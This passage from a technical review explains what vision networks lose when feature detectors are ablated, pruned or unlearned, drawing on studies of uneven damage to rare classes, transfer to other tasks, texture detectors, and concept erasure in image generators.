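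The most relevant experiment covering several tasks removes thousands of entries at once. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) shifted pictures by one patch and checked whether each entry in CLIP stayed active on the same content. Entries that did were "local", and the rest depended more on the wider scene. Detectors for textures such as fur should mostly be local. Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's contribution and trained new linear read-outs for three tasks. The table gives the results for the smallest and the highest-resolution of their three models.

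| Model and entries removed | Classification accuracy | Segmentation IoU | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16, none | 74.8% | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| CLIP-B/16, local | 64.9% | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| CLIP-B/16, wider scene | 75.5% | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, none | 80.7% | 24.9 | 0.806 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, local | 82.9% | 15.5 | 0.883 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, wider scene | 82.1% | 24.0 | 0.789 |

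In the smaller model, removing the local entries harmed all three tasks, segmentation by far the most. In the larger model, it harmed segmentation and depth estimation but improved classification. Local entries make up about 70% of both dictionaries, so some of the difference between the groups of entries may reflect how much Ro and colleagues removed. Subtracting the entries also leaves behind whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and a new read-out can still use it.

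## What is lost when a network is pruned to save computation?

A pruned network can keep almost all of its average accuracy but lose much more accuracy on a few classes, or on tasks that nobody tested during pruning. Accuracy falls most on rare classes and on images that were already hard to classify. Texture recognition seems to decline fairly little, although few studies have tested this.

### How engineers choose what to remove

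The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter if it multiplies a large activation, so other rules estimate how much the loss would rise without a given part. Garg, Zhang and Guan (2023), in *Structured Pruning for Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks*, describe a popular one, the Taylor criterion. It uses the gradient $g_i$ of each weight $w_i$, which is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. Setting all of a filter's weights to zero changes the loss by roughly $-\sum_i g_i w_i$, and the filter's importance is the square of this:

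$$I=\Big(\sum_i g_i w_i\Big)^2.$$

The engineer adds up the scores over many batches of images, removes the lowest-scoring filters, trains the network a little more and repeats.

Structured pruning removes whole units, while unstructured pruning removes single weights throughout the network, so most units remain but have fewer inputs. Much of the evidence on uneven damage comes from unstructured pruning, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of losing a particular detector than the ablation experiments are.

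Both rules can discard a unit that matters a lot for only a few images. Suppose that removing unit A raises the loss on one class by 5 and leaves 999 others unchanged, while removing unit B raises the loss on all 1,000 classes by 0.01. If the classes are equally common, the average loss rises by 0.005 without A and by 0.01 without B, so A is removed first. If A's class is a tenth as common as each of the others, A's score falls to about a tenth of that. A task that isn't part of the loss adds nothing to the score, so a stripe unit needed only for a future read-out can score close to zero.

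Retraining has the same limitation, because it repairs only the tasks and classes it includes, as Miao and Dobs found when they retrained on faces alone.

### Uneven damage across classes

In an early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50s on ImageNet at each level of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy had.

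| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% threshold, about 50 classes would pass this test by chance, so the 68 that passed at the lowest pruning level are weak evidence. The 170 at the next level are much stronger evidence, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than one point. Some of these classes did better than average after pruning, but the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

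Hooker and colleagues identified the images for which pruning changed the networks' most common answer. At 90% pruning, this was about one test image in ten. The unpruned network classified only 39.8% of a sample of these images correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. When 85 people examined a mixture of these and other images, they judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the others. Texture may well help with some of these distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, but the study didn't test that.

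In *Prune Responsibly*, Paganini (2020) looked for the properties that make a class vulnerable to pruning. The study covered 120,906 pruned models, made from four network designs, eight datasets of small images and several pruning methods. Paganini used a regression to predict the accuracy on each class from the share of weights removed, the accuracy before pruning, how common the class was in training and how complex its images were. Rare and complex classes had lower accuracy after pruning, even after accounting for the other factors.

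The number of models overstates how much independent evidence there is, because each training run produced up to 20 of them in successive rounds of pruning. Paganini also measured an image's complexity only by the variety of its pixel values (its entropy), which stays the same if the pixels are shuffled. The result therefore can't show whether classes with a distinctive texture are more vulnerable to pruning.

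One of Paganini's examples shows how small an affected group can be. Pruning removed about 98.6% of the weights in a network that recognized handwritten digits, and its average accuracy fell from about 97% to 78%. The average losses were similar for three groups of writers, but accuracy on one person's digits fell from 100% to 47.7%. This was an extreme case picked from many writers, so chance may account for some of the drop. But pruning also tended to reduce accuracy more on slanted digits, which suggests that the network had become less able to handle slanted writing.

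### Why some groups lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the uneven losses by approximating how pruning changes each group's loss. A group can be a class or a set of people. If pruning changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the average loss on group $a$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_a\approx g_a\cdot\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H_a\,\Delta\theta.$$

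Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, and $H_a$, the Hessian, describes how sharply that loss curves. Every group experiences the same change in weights, so any difference between groups must come from these two terms. The change in loss can't exceed

$$\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert+\tfrac12\,\lambda(H_a)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda(H_a)$ is the largest curvature in any direction, apart from a remainder that is small when $\Delta\theta$ is small.

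Rare groups tend to have large gradients. Training brings the gradient of the overall loss close to zero, but the gradients of individual groups can be far from zero if they cancel out. If group A makes up 90% of the images and group B 10%, then $0.9\,g_A+0.1\,g_B=0$, so group B's gradient is nine times as long as group A's and points the opposite way. With more than two groups, group size no longer determines the order of gradient lengths, but Tran and colleagues found that rarer groups still tended to have larger gradients among five groups in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs.

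The curvature depends partly on how close a group's images are to the decision boundary, where the network is undecided between two answers. If a network chooses between two classes and gives one of them probability $p$, this closeness appears in the bound on the curvature as $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A small change in the weights can easily reverse the network's answer at $p=0.5$ but is unlikely to at $p=0.99$. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that the affected images were often ones the unpruned network got wrong.

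A single weight can illustrate both effects. Suppose its value is 0.2, so removing it gives $\Delta\theta=-0.2$. Let the gradients be 0.1 for group A and −0.9 for group B, and the curvatures 1 and 10:

- Group A: $0.1\times(-0.2)+\tfrac12\times1\times0.04=0$
- Group B: $-0.9\times(-0.2)+\tfrac12\times10\times0.04=0.38$

The overall loss rises by only 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038, a tenth of the rise in group B. The Taylor criterion does even worse if it uses the gradient over all images, because that gradient is zero, which makes the weight's score zero. Squaring each small batch's score before adding them avoids some of this cancellation.

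Tran and colleagues pruned a ResNet-18 trained to predict the group labels in UTKFace, where 42% of the photographs are labelled "White" and 7% "Others". Accuracy on the "White" group hardly changed, and rose at high levels of pruning, while accuracy on the "Others" group fell steeply. This agrees with their account but doesn't confirm its details. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, which may be far above the actual loss, and it is accurate only for small changes, whereas removing 90% of the weights is a large one.

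### Limiting the damage to each group

To narrow the gap between the best and worst groups, Tran and colleagues retrain the pruned network while pushing every group's loss towards the overall loss. This often worked, but it sometimes reduced overall accuracy substantially. In a small network pruned by 90%, the gap between age groups fell from 13.4 to 5 points, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. At 70% pruning, the gap widened slightly.

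Equal losses are also not quite the right target, because the groups may have differed before pruning. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, instead limit the accuracy that each group loses because of pruning. If $\Delta_g$ is the drop in accuracy for group $g$ and $\Delta$ the overall drop, the pruned network must satisfy

$$\Delta_g-\Delta\le\varepsilon$$

for every group. With $\varepsilon$ set to 2 points and an overall drop of 1 point, no group may lose more than 3. During retraining, the method gives more weight to any group that exceeds its limit.

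The table shows the excess loss of the worst group, in percentage points, after removing 92.5% of the weights. The groups are race and gender combinations in UTKFace and the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and retraining | Training images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, ordinary | 30.7 | 3.6 |
| UTKFace, with limits | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 3.0 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100, with limits | 1.6 | 13.8 |

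The limits worked well on the training images but made little difference on new ones. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that all the methods they tested fail to prevent the uneven damage on unseen data. In CIFAR-100, this is probably because the pruned networks classified over 99% of the training images correctly but only about 65% of the new ones, so there was hardly any loss on the training images left to correct. The figures for new images also exaggerate the problem, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and chance alone could make the worst class look several points worse than average.

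### Pruned backbones on new tasks

The same problem can arise when engineers prune a backbone using one task and later attach read-outs for others. Iofinova, Peste and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Do Sparse ImageNet Models Transfer?*, tested this on 12 tasks, including Cimpoi and colleagues' 47 textures. They took ResNet-50s pruned by different methods on ImageNet, froze them and trained a linear read-out for each task. These are the accuracies of three of the methods with 80% of the weights removed:

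| Pruning method | ImageNet | Textures | Aircraft models | Car models | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 73.5% | 49.2% | 53.4% | 92.6% |
| WoodFisher | 76.7% | 70.8% | 40.0% | 44.9% | 92.2% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 76.4% | 71.2% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 92.5% |
| AC/DC | 76.2% | 74.4% | 55.1% | 56.6% | 92.3% |

Pruning with WoodFisher, which estimates the curvature of the loss, preserved almost all ImageNet accuracy but lost 9 points on aircraft and nearly 3 on textures. AC/DC, which alternates between training the full and the pruned network, had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the three but did better than the unpruned network on textures, aircraft and cars. Accuracy on the original task is therefore a poor predictor of how well a pruned backbone will do on other tasks.

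Missing filters don't explain these differences, because WoodFisher completely removed only 0.9% of the convolutional filters and AC/DC only 2.9%. WoodFisher's losses must come mainly from changes in what the remaining filters compute. Much of the loss was reversible. When Iofinova and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights on each new task, the networks pruned with WoodFisher and gradual magnitude pruning did nearly as well as the unpruned network.

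Texture recognition was fairly robust even under heavier pruning. With 95% of the weights removed, five networks each lost less on textures (0.6 to 3.1 points) than on ImageNet (2.8 to 6.7 points). The comparison somewhat favours textures, because the read-out was trained after pruning and telling 47 textures apart may need less detail than telling 1,000 classes apart.

Transformers differ widely in how well they withstand pruning. Viespoli and Nanni used 512 unlabelled ImageNet photographs to choose which layers to remove, then trained new linear read-outs for 12 datasets, ranging from plankton to tree bark. DINOv2 kept a median of 98.0% of its original accuracy after losing half of its 80 attention and neuron layers. DINOv3, a later model, lost accuracy at every level of pruning. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that DINOv3 has less spare capacity because its developers had already condensed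 it from a much larger model.

Of the 12 datasets, the bark dataset comes closest to testing texture. SwinV2, another transformer, recognised bark slightly better after moderate pruning. But each read-out was trained for only five passes through the training images, so the pruned network's features may simply have been quicker to learn from.

The networks again did worse on rare classes than they did overall. On the six datasets with classes of unequal size, Viespoli and Nanni compared accuracy with the macro F1 score, which gives every class equal weight. The F1 score was 9.2 points lower than accuracy before pruning and 12.3 points lower after they removed eight layers or blocks. They attribute most of the gap to training the read-outs only briefly, and only the 3.1-point increase to pruning.

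Simoncini, Dorkenwald and Blankevoort (2025), in *Elastic ViTs from Pretrained Models without Retraining*, also prune transformers without labels. They score parts of the network by combining gradients with estimates of how the parts interact. Avoiding labels keeps the choice of what to prune from depending on one set of classes. But any such score still depends on the images used to compute it, so a detector for a pattern that is rare in those images could look unimportant.

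### Networks trained on several tasks

If the engineer knows all the tasks in advance, the pruning criterion can include them. However, adding up the tasks' losses can hide a unit's importance. If removing a unit raises the depth loss by 0.5 and lowers the segmentation loss by 0.5, the sum doesn't change. A task with a larger loss also has more influence on the sum.

Garg and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 backbone with three heads, which labelled the regions of indoor scenes, estimated depth and predicted the direction each surface faced. They chose what to remove by applying the Taylor criterion to the summed loss, and compared the network with 29% and 83% of its parameters removed. Between these two levels, accuracy in labelling pixels fell from 46.0% to 35.8% and the relative depth error rose by 49%, but the average error in surface direction barely changed, from 18.5 to 18.7 degrees. The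 shared backbone therefore lost much more of what it needed for labelling and depth than for surface direction.

An alternative method, CosPrune, removes filters for which the tasks' gradients point in conflicting directions. At 83% pruning, it kept pixel accuracy at 41.7% and limited the rise in depth error to 25%. But CosPrune ignores the size of the gradients, so it can keep a filter that hardly matters to any task if the tasks' gradients point in similar directions.

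Garg and colleagues then reset the pruned networks' weights to random values and retrained each network using the best of three learning rates. At about 83% pruning, pixel accuracy rose to 41.8% for the Taylor network and 44.4% for CosPrune. Neither method was consistently better across all network sizes. So some of the apparent damage came from a poor starting point for retraining, not from losing particular filters.

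Another approach scores the shared weights separately for each task. In *CUT*, Zhou, Bao and colleagues (2025) rank the weights by the size of each task's gradient and keep a weight if it ranks highly for at least one task. This protects weights that matter for only one task. They tested the method on Tiny-Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes with five tasks, removing 50% of the weights and retraining briefly. Segmentation, keypoint detection and edge detection improved slightly, but the depth error rose by 7% and the median error in surface direction rose from 10.0 to 13.5 degrees.

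Competing methods did far worse on surface direction, with median errors of about 40 degrees. But some of them restart training from early or random weights, and 200 rounds of retraining left their networks little time to recover. Keeping every weight that ranks highly for any task can also leave a larger network. If a method selects 10% of the shared weights for each of two tasks, it keeps between 10% and 20% in total, depending on how much the selections overlap.

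When Zhou, Bao and colleagues kept only the weights that most tasks ranked highly, predictions of depth and surface direction improved, but the segmentation IoU fell from 0.33 to 0.26. Majority voting can thus remove weights that matter to a minority of tasks, much as averaging over classes can harm performance on a rare class.

### Do texture detectors survive?

None of these studies identified which feature detectors the damaged classes or tasks had lost. A class may lose accuracy because pruning removed a texture or shape detector it depends on, or because many small changes moved its images across the decision boundary.

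In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested whether pruning reduces the number of units that detect recognizable concepts. They repeatedly removed the smallest weights from three ResNet-50s, each time resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training and then retraining. They then used network dissection to check which of 2,048 units near the output matched a concept. The number of matching units stayed about the same until the networks had lost more than 83% of their weights, which was also when accuracy began to fall.

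Individual units changed more than this total did. After the networks had lost 89% of their weights, nearly 80% of the units that had matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before. So only a little over half of the original detectors kept their concept. Other units must have replaced many of the rest, since the total fell only slightly.

Frankle and Bau give separate counts for different kinds of concepts in only one network. In that network, object and scene concepts varied more than simpler concepts such as textures and were more likely to disappear under extreme pruning, so texture detectors are probably not lost first. This may not hold for structured pruning, which removes whole filters, because Frankle and Bau removed only weights and left all 2,048 units available to learn a texture again. They note that removing filters might have very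 different effects.

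## What happens when detectors are removed to make a model forget?

Making a network forget a class or concept, called machine unlearning, tends to reduce its performance on similar classes. Methods that limit this harm often leave enough features for the network to relearn the target easily. Developers may use unlearning when someone withdraws their photographs under a privacy law, for example, or to stop an image generator from producing violent pictures.

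The aim is to make the model forget the target and keep everything else. The usual standard for comparison is a model retrained from scratch without the target's data. Retraining is slow, so most methods edit the existing model to approximate the retrained one. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026), retraining a small classifier took 26 minutes, while the approximate methods took between two seconds and six minutes.

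Shared features create a conflict between making a class hard to recover and keeping what the network would have learned without it. If the toy network were retrained without zebras, it would still learn to detect stripes for pedestrian crossings. Switching off the stripe unit removes that ability, but leaving it on makes "zebra" easy to recover.

### Removing trees from an image generator

One of the cleaner removals was done in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures. It works in the opposite direction to a classifier, so its tree units are active where a tree is about to appear in the picture, rather than detecting one already there.

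Bau and colleagues used network dissection to find which of the 512 units in one layer of a church-scene generator best matched trees, then set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, so almost half of it remained. Buildings looked the same as before, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The generator had evidently computed parts of the buildings that its finished pictures didn't show. The evidence that buildings were intact comes from example pictures, not from a measurement.

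Some objects are harder to remove. In an earlier paper, *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) removed 20 units at a time from a generator of conference rooms. This erased most of the people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, and in some scenes the generator replaced them with similar objects, such as paintings. The researchers suggest that a generator can drop only objects that were optional in the training pictures, whereas nearly all conference rooms have chairs and nearly all bedrooms have windows.

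The same paper shows why average picture quality is a poor test for side effects. Removing 20 units that people had linked to visual flaws made the pictures more realistic, lowering the FID (a measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones) from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units instead barely changed the FID (43.17), although some of those units may matter for particular objects.

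These experiments removed object units, which are most common in the generator's middle layers. Units for materials, edges and colours are mostly in later layers. Removing a wood unit there would probably alter doors, floors and tables together, but neither paper tested this.

Newer generators are mostly diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up step by step, guided by a text prompt. Erasing one concept from them can affect similar ones. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "red car" also affected pictures of red buses, but erasing "car" failed to erase "red car". *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that similar categories can still become weaker even when an edit is restricted to the relevant part of the picture. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) adds that erasure guided by example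 images can suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose.

### Damage to similar examples

Dolgova and Stich measured this kind of damage in classifiers. They trained ResNet-56, a convolutional network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then had it forget half of its training images of couches. To find out where an unlearned network differed from the retrained one, they used this procedure:

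1. Record the original network's activations just before the output for every image.
2. Average the activations over the forgotten images.
3. Score every other image by the cosine similarity between its activations and this average.
4. Sort the images into bins by similarity, and compare the two networks' accuracy in each bin $B$:

$$\Delta(B)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{retrained}}(B)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{unlearned}}(B).$$

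The differences were largest in the bins most similar to the forgotten couches, for both training and new images. Retraining also changes some answers, so comparing with the retrained network instead of the original avoids counting those changes as damage.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the retrained network and four unlearning methods. Influence Unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the forgotten images and changes them to match. Gradient ascent reverses training on those images, and random labelling trains the network to give arbitrary answers for them.

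| Method | All new images | New couches | Retained training couches | Forgotten couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1 | 49.6 | 99.7 | 47.4 |
| Influence Unlearning | 71.5 | 32.0 | 74.6 | 70.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6 | 31.0 | 66.6 | 68.6 |
| Random labelling | 67.9 | 50.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8 | 43.0 | 97.4 | 53.4 |

Influence Unlearning is only 0.6 points less accurate than the retrained network on new images overall, but 17.6 points less accurate on new couches. Across the other 99 classes, the average loss is only about 0.4 points.

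The last two columns show that the method also failed to make the network forget the right images. The retrained network recognises 99.7% of the couches it trained on and 47.4% of the forgotten ones, which are new to it. After Influence Unlearning, the figures are 74.6% and 70.6%. The network has become worse at recognising couches in general, and it still recognises the forgotten ones almost as often as the rest.

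A simple linear model helps explain why damage gathers near the forgotten images. Suppose that the model's prediction for an image with features $x$ is $\theta\cdot x$. Gradient ascent on a forgotten image $x_f$ adds some multiple of $x_f$ to the weights $\theta$. The prediction for another image $x_q$ then changes by the same multiple of $x_q\cdot x_f$. Dolgova and Stich show that the average extra error, compared with retraining, is approximately proportional to

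$$(x_q\cdot x_f)^2.$$

If both feature vectors have length 1, the extra error is 81 times as large for an image with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one as for an image with a similarity of 0.1. Removing one of two overlapping directions spreads damage in much the same way.

Further training on the retained images only partly fixes this. In a related model of random labelling, Dolgova and Stich prove that it can restore the retrained model's predictions on those images but not, in general, on new images that resemble the forgotten ones. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, therefore aims to give the forgotten images better labels, using the predictions of a small network trained on the retained images most similar to them. This brought accuracy much closer to that of retraining, although accuracy on new images of couches still fell by 6.6 points. When the small network was trained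 on random retained images instead, accuracy on new couch images fell by 12 points, and accuracy on the forgotten ones fell to 20.0%, far below the retrained network's 47.4%.

The images most similar to forgotten couches probably include many other couches, so the table shows damage within one class. Damage can also cross classes. In a smaller experiment, a handwritten-digit network made to forget every 9 lost more accuracy on other digits whose activations resembled those of a 9. The similarity score combines all features, so neither experiment shows whether the damage spread through textures, shapes or something else.

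### Removing only what a class doesn't share

If damage spreads through overlapping features, one remedy is to remove only the part of a class that doesn't overlap with the others. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) do this in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, using a method called DAMP. It edits the weights once, without any further training. For each stage of the network, the steps are:

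1. Average the activations that enter the next layer over the images of each class. Let $\mu_f$ be the average for the forgotten class, and let the columns of the matrix $R$ be the averages for the retained classes.
2. Find the weighted sum of the retained averages that comes closest to $\mu_f$. This is $RR^{+}\mu_f$, where $R^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$.
3. Subtract it from $\mu_f$ to get the part that the retained averages can't explain, and scale the result to length 1:

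$$d=\mu_f-RR^{+}\mu_f,\qquad q=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

4. Weaken the next layer's response to this direction by changing its weights from $W$ to

$$W'=W\,(I-\alpha\,qq^{\top}).$$

The direction $q$ is at right angles to every retained average, so the new weights respond to those averages exactly as before. The weights' response to $q$ shrinks to $1-\alpha$ times its previous size. To make the model forget several classes, DAMP finds a direction for each and removes all of them together.

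The strength $\alpha$ depends on how deep the stage is and how well a probe can separate the forgotten classes from the others there. If the probe's accuracy is $a$ at stage $\ell$ of $L$, then $\alpha=(2a-1)\,\ell/L$, or 0 if the probe does worse than chance. At the second of five stages, with a probe accuracy of 80%, $\alpha$ is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At the last stage, with an accuracy of 95%, it is 0.9. Hatami and colleagues make smaller edits in early layers because classes share more low-level features there.

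This rule should protect early texture detectors. But Islam and colleagues estimated that texture accounts for about a third of the units in ResNet-50's last stage, where DAMP makes its largest edits. DAMP protects late texture detectors only to the extent that they contribute to the retained classes' averages.

The toy network shows what happens when a class has nothing of its own. Write each picture as its activations for stripes, horse shape and road:

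- zebra: (1, 1, 0)
- horse: (0, 1, 0)
- crossing: (1, 0, 1)
- plain road: (0, 0, 1)

The zebra's representation equals the horse's plus the crossing's minus the plain road's. Because it is a combination of the retained classes, $d$ is zero and DAMP changes nothing. The stripe detector stays intact, but the network still recognises zebras. If a fourth unit responded only to a zebra's upright mane, $d$ would lie along that unit, and DAMP would weaken the next layer's response to it. Whether the network then forgot zebras would depend on how much its output relied on the mane.

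A class is less likely to have its own direction when the network has many classes and few channels. This may explain some of DAMP's results. The table gives per cent accuracy on the retained classes after 5% of the classes were forgotten, with one run per row. "Masking" means blocking the network from outputting the forgotten classes, without changing any weights.

| Network and dataset | Original | Retrained | DAMP | Masking |
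|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| Five-layer network, Tiny ImageNet | 54.8 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 54.9 |

Accuracy on the forgotten classes fell to zero in every case. DAMP did little harm to the retained classes except in the last row, where they lost 20 points. The five-layer network has 128 channels before its output, and Tiny ImageNet has 190 retained classes, so the class averages probably span all 128 dimensions. That would leave no separate direction to remove there, and the forgetting would have to come from edits to earlier, more widely shared layers. DAMP did much less harm to ResNet-18, which has 512 channels at that point. Hatami and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and testing it would require varying the number of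 channels.

They also increased $\alpha$ by hand in some experiments. For a transformer trained on Tiny ImageNet, they added 3 to every value, which would put $\alpha$ between 3 and 4. Taken literally, this reverses the next layer's response to the direction and makes that response two to three times as strong, instead of removing it.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to diffusion models in *HOSE*. They edit the layers that connect the prompt to the picture, allowing only changes that have almost no effect on a list of concepts to preserve. If the columns of $C_P$ represent those concepts' prompts, the change in weights $\Delta W$ must satisfy $\Delta W\,C_P\approx 0$. The strictness of this constraint varies by layer, because shallow layers mostly hold textures and edges that many concepts share. The edited model produced 80% less harmful content than the original, with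 some loss of picture quality. The constraint doesn't protect concepts that aren't on the list, even if they share a texture with the erased one.

### Keeping weights that several concepts use

Another way to protect shared features is to count how many concepts use them. Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) do this in *Forget-It-All*, which removes several concepts at once from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. They call the parts they remove "neurons", but each is a single weight connecting one input channel to one output channel.

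To find the weights that matter for "golf ball", they compare prompts such as "a golf ball on the table" and "a table". They score each weight by its size, the strength of its input and how closely its input and output vary together. If the average score is $\mu_c$ with the concept in the prompt and $\mu_b$ without it, and $\sigma_b$ is the usual variation without it, the weight's sensitivity to the concept is

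$$S=\max(0,\ \mu_c-\mu_b-\sigma_b).$$

Deng and colleagues combine these scores over the steps of image generation and list a small fraction of weights for each concept. Removing every listed weight severely reduced image quality, because some weights were on the lists for most of the concepts. They therefore keep any weight on at least a chosen share of the lists and set the other listed weights to zero. For example, with ten concepts and a share of one half, they keep any weight on five or more lists.

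In one test, the model had to forget five kinds of object and keep five others. A separate classifier then recognised the intended object in only 2.1% of the model's pictures of forgotten objects and 76.7% of its pictures of preserved ones. ConceptPrune, an earlier method that removes a concept's neurons without this protection, did about as well on forgetting (2.7%) but much worse on preserving (52.4%). The difference in preservation was largest for gas pumps, at 67.9% against 22.5% for ConceptPrune.

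*Forget-It-All* only partly protected the five preserved objects. Before any removal, the classifier recognised an average of 94.3% of the pictures of them, so the method lost almost 18 points. Some of this loss may not have been necessary for forgetting. MACE, another method in the comparison, forgot far less, with 58.5% of the target pictures still recognisable, yet kept only 78.2% on the preserved objects. There is also no retrained copy of Stable Diffusion to show how much accuracy retraining would have lost.

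The rule for keeping weights counts only the concepts to be forgotten, so it can remove weights that other concepts need. If the concepts to be forgotten are zebras, trucks, churches, golf balls and French horns, a weight used to detect stripes might be selected only for zebras and removed, although tigers and pedestrian crossings also need it. If they were instead five striped animals, the rule would count the same weight as widely useful and keep it, which could make the animals easier to recover. With only one concept to forget, the rule as written would keep every selected weight.

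In the experiment most relevant to texture, Deng and colleagues removed the styles of five painters, including Van Gogh and Monet. The score for how closely pictures matched the prompts for those painters fell from 42.1 to 27.5, where higher means a closer match. Pictures generated from captions of everyday photographs became slightly worse, with the FID rising from 14.5 to 16.7. These captions wouldn't reveal damage to the styles of other painters with similar brushwork. The researchers also note that quality declines when hundreds of concepts are removed, because the method then has to remove more weights.

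### Classes that disappear only from the output

A network trained to forget a class can stop naming it and still have the features needed to recognise it. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. They used several methods to make ResNet-18 forget one class, then froze its features and trained a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class in per cent.

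| Model | Output, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Output, CIFAR-100 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 79.0 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 67.2 |
| UNSIR with class-mean outputs | 12.9 | 31.2 | 21.0 | 35.2 |

After random labelling on CIFAR-10, the network never predicted the forgotten class, but a probe still recognised it almost as well as before. Gao and colleagues found that such unlearning methods mainly change the output layer. Normally, the output weights for a class point in roughly the same direction as the class's average activations. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from that direction and left the other classes' weights mostly aligned. Changing only the output layer worked about as well by the usual measures. For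 random labelling on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4% when only the output layer could change and 92.9% without that restriction.

A probe on the retrained network's features recognises 77.4% of the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 and 85.2% on CIFAR-100, even though the network has never seen that class. Features learned from other classes are enough, just as features learned from crossings and horses are enough to recognise a zebra. A successful probe therefore does not prove that unlearning failed. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy was about 15 points higher after random labelling than after retraining, but on CIFAR-100 it was no higher.

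To force the features to change, Gao and colleagues fix each class's output weights to the class's average activations, so the network can't forget a class just by changing those weights. The strongest result came from combining this with UNSIR, a method that damages the forgotten class with specially designed noise and then repairs the network on the retained data. The probe's accuracy fell to 31.2% on CIFAR-10 and 35.2% on CIFAR-100, well below the figures for retraining, but the network itself still classified some of the forgotten images correctly. When combined with random labelling, fixing the output weights lowered the probe's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 85.7%, so this approach doesn't always reduce the probe's accuracy more than retraining does.

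Hatami and colleagues also use probes, because masking gives nearly perfect output scores without removing anything. Their selectivity score is the drop in a probe's ability to separate forgotten from retained classes, minus the drop in its accuracy among the retained classes. In a test that made a small network forget cats and dogs, DAMP scored closer to retraining on this measure than the other methods did.

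### Features that retraining adds

The methods described so far all try to weaken or remove something. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich show in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (November 2026) that retraining can also produce features the original network didn't have.

Their mathematical example has a simple shortcut that predicts the label for every image, and two other signals, each positive or negative. In most images, the product of these two signals has the same sign as the label. In the small group to be forgotten, the product has the opposite sign but is much larger (99 times as large if the group is 1% of the data), so the two groups cancel out in training. A model trained on everything learns only the shortcut. When the small group is removed, the product becomes useful, and the retrained model relies on it almost entirely.

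No amount of switching off units could turn the first model into the second. Random labelling also fails to do this, even with further training on the retained data. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance of features, but can take almost as long as retraining.

Dolgova and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a small vision transformer. They removed 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and compared groups of 20 networks, because features vary between training runs. They defined a feature as a pattern of responses over a set of images that recurs among the main directions of variation in the networks' activations. If the retrained networks have features with strengths $w_t$, the share missing from the unlearned networks is

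$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_t w_t^2 d_t^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}},$$

where $d_t$ is 0 if some unlearned network has a close match for feature $t$ and 1 if none has anything like it.

The retrained network lost some features and gained others, to a similar extent. On the forgotten classes, none of the eight unlearning methods closely reproduced the result of retraining. Some left the network close to the original, while others changed it substantially without bringing it closer to the retrained one.

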